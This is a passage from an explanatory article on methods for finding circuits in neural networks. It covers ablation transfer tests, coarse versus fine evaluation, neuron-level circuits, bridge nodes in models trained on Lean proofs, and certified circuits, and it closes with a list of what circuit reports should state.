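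Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in layers 1 to 3 damaged copying but not the memorised table, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The researchers checked this before extracting any circuits, so they knew the two rules depended on different components.

In all six models, the transfer test showed that connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. Transfer efficiency between the rules averaged −0.06. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules.

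The control is an easy case because one rule relies on attention and the other on MLPs, so it doesn't show that the test would detect two mechanisms that share most of their components. In the frequency experiment, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The benefit from a mechanism that helped with one word in a thousand would be far too small to detect.

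### How coarse evaluation inflates a circuit's score

The transfer test kept only the connections ACDC had selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. If an attention head sends information to 100 later components and the circuit includes one of those connections, this coarser evaluation keeps all 100.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* scored the connections common to all five conditions with both the finer and the coarser method. The coarser method gave an accuracy 22 percentage points higher in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where connections that mostly failed at the task appeared almost perfect. Coarse evaluation can therefore hide missing connections, including any that matter only on certain inputs.

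### Specialised neurons inside shared layers

The finest-grained circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treat each MLP layer as a single component, so a circuit that includes a connection from an MLP layer includes the output of every neuron in it. Rare and common words could depend on entirely different neurons in the same layer, and their circuits would still transfer perfectly. The study therefore doesn't contradict the evidence for neurons that mainly affect rare tokens.

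*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* shows how much the choice of unit matters by comparing circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers with circuits made of single neurons. It used five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters each and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the name task and school science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of the examples. They measured consistency as the share of an example's selected units that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a task's circuit to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on that task, then subtracted the average drop when they set the other tasks' circuits to zero instead.

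| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity (average) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

A second method of estimating effects gave a similar contrast. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. Removing a whole MLP layer can damage many unrelated tasks even if each task uses different neurons within it.

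The low consistency of the neuron circuits is harder to interpret. Some neurons may be specialised for the words in a particular example. Others may be interchangeable, with small differences between examples determining which rank highest. The estimates are also noisy, as the two ways of estimating effects gave neuron circuits for the same task that shared only 16% of their neurons. A transfer test would help here too. If the neurons selected on one example also worked on another, the difference between the two selections would not be evidence of specialisation.

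Specificity also varied between tasks. Removing the neuron circuit found for the name task did not change accuracy on that task. Other neurons may have compensated, or the method may have chosen the wrong neurons.

### Components needed only when rules combine

Stronger evidence of specialisation comes from removing the components that seem specific to one kind of input and finding that performance drops only on those inputs. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, did this with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. Some proofs use a single rule, such as proving "*p* and *q*" from *p* and *q*. Others combine rules, such as proving "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" from the same two facts.

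Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit for each type of proof. They call units *bridge nodes* if they belong to the circuit for a combined proof but not to the circuits for its single rules. These units are MLP neurons and individual channels of attention output, so the experiment is much finer-grained than one on whole layers. They replaced the bridge nodes' activations with averages and tested the model on 200 examples of each type.

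The clearest results came from a model that had undergone reinforcement learning and had 75% of its weights fixed at zero:

| Combined proof | Accuracy, intact | Bridge nodes ablated | Single-rule proofs, same ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*p* and *q*) or *r* | 100% | 93.0% | 100% |
| (*p* or *q*) and *r* | 99.5% | 94.0% | 99.5–100% |
| (*p* and *q*) or (*r* and *s*) | 99.0% | 46.0% | 99.5–100% |
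| (*p* and *q*) and *r* | 99.5% | 40.5% | 100% |
| (*p* or *q*) or *r* | 97.5% | 29.5% | 100% |

A researcher who tested only single-rule proofs would have concluded that these units were redundant. They number from about 3,100 to 20,500, depending on the proof.

The result was less consistent in three other trained models. Across all four models and five types of combined proof, ablating the bridge nodes lowered accuracy by more than 5 points in 11 of 20 cases. In one model without the restriction on its weights, accuracy on "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" stayed at 53.5% after nearly 54,000 bridge nodes were ablated. Those nodes were outside the single-rule circuits, but ablating them provided no evidence that the combined proof needed them.

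Combined proofs may also be more fragile than single-rule ones, in which case general damage would affect them first. Sheng and Fu compared equal numbers of bridge nodes and other circuit units, matched by type, layer and selection score. In the model shown in the table, ablating the other units reduced accuracy to at most 8.5% on combined proofs and 41% on single-rule ones. Ablating the matched bridge nodes left accuracy at 79% to 97% on combined proofs and at least 99.5% on single-rule ones.

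This comparison shows that removing the bridge nodes does less damage overall, and that the damage falls mainly on combined proofs. It doesn't fully rule out that combined proofs are simply more fragile, because a milder general disturbance might also affect only the harder proofs. A researcher could test this by weakening the other units until single-rule accuracy just begins to fall, then checking whether accuracy on combined proofs has already dropped as much as it does when the bridge nodes are removed.

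### Keeping only the stable components

When a circuit changes with the prompts, one remedy is to extract it many times and keep the parts that recur. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure with a mathematical guarantee. The procedure makes 1,000 reduced versions of the data set, giving each example a 60% chance of deletion in each version, and runs an existing circuit-finding method on every version. At the paper's usual threshold of 95%, it keeps components that are reliably included in more than 95% of the runs and rejects those that are reliably left out of more than 95%. It abstains on the rest, which also leaves them out of the final circuit.

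The guarantee follows from the deletions. Suppose someone changes one example in the original data set. That example is missing from 60% of the reduced versions anyway, so the change can affect at most 40% of the runs. A component that appeared in more than 95% of runs must still appear in more than 55%, which is a majority. In general, if *p* is the probability of deletion and *τ* is the threshold, the majority survives any *k* changes as long as

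*τ* − (1 − *p*^*k*) ≥ 0.5.

With *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, this allows one change. Raising *p* to 0.99 allows 59 changes, the largest number that Anani and colleagues report, but each run then uses only about 1% of the examples.

The certified circuits were much smaller than those found by the ordinary method. On GPT-2 small's name task, the certified circuit reached full accuracy with 12.9% of the model's connections, compared with 30%. In an image network, the procedure dropped units that responded to hands and wrists from the "digital watch" circuit and kept those that responded to watch faces.

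The image circuits were also more accurate, but that doesn't make them better accounts of the network. On one collection of difficult photographs, the certified circuits averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 7% for the full network. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always named that class would score 100%. Removing evidence for competing classes can raise this score while making the circuit less faithful to the network.

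The procedure can also discard specialised components. Suppose a component matters for only one of 100 examples, and the circuit-finding method selects it only when that example is present. The component will appear in about 40% of the runs, so the procedure will abstain and the circuit will omit it. If the data set contains no such example, the component will appear in none of the runs, and the procedure will reject it with high confidence. The guarantee limits the effect of changing a few examples, but does not cover adding a new kind of input.

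Parallel copies could also disappear if the deletions cause a method such as ACDC to choose one copy in half of the runs and the other in the rest, because neither would then reach 95%. A stable circuit can therefore be incomplete because of either specialisation or compensation.

### What a careful report states

Readers can judge how far a circuit claim extends only if the report includes these details:

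- The prompts, including the templates, the word lists and the number of independent examples. For the name circuit, a list of eight objects is a more informative description than a million pairs.
- The ablation, including the replacement values and whether it kept individual connections or everything a component sends. The Python circuit's worst failures depended heavily on one corrupted prompt.
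- The slices scored, with the worst results as well as the average, and the results of running each slice's circuit on the other slices.
- The joint removals tried, including the sets that had no effect. If the researcher removed only one component at a time, the report should say so.
- The scope of the claim, including the model, the task and the size of the units. A result about whole MLP layers doesn't show that different inputs use the same neurons.

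Sheng and Fu would also report the rule for breaking ties and a random baseline. They compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in two models and found an average overlap of 0.67 when they broke ties by the heads' order in the network, but 0.03 when they broke them at random. Many heads had equal scores, so breaking ties by order selected the same heads in both models.

The original experiments on the name circuit support the claim that its 26 heads preserve 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on sentences from 15 templates when mean ablation removes the information from the other heads. They don't show that GPT-2 small uses only these heads whenever it has to work out who received something.
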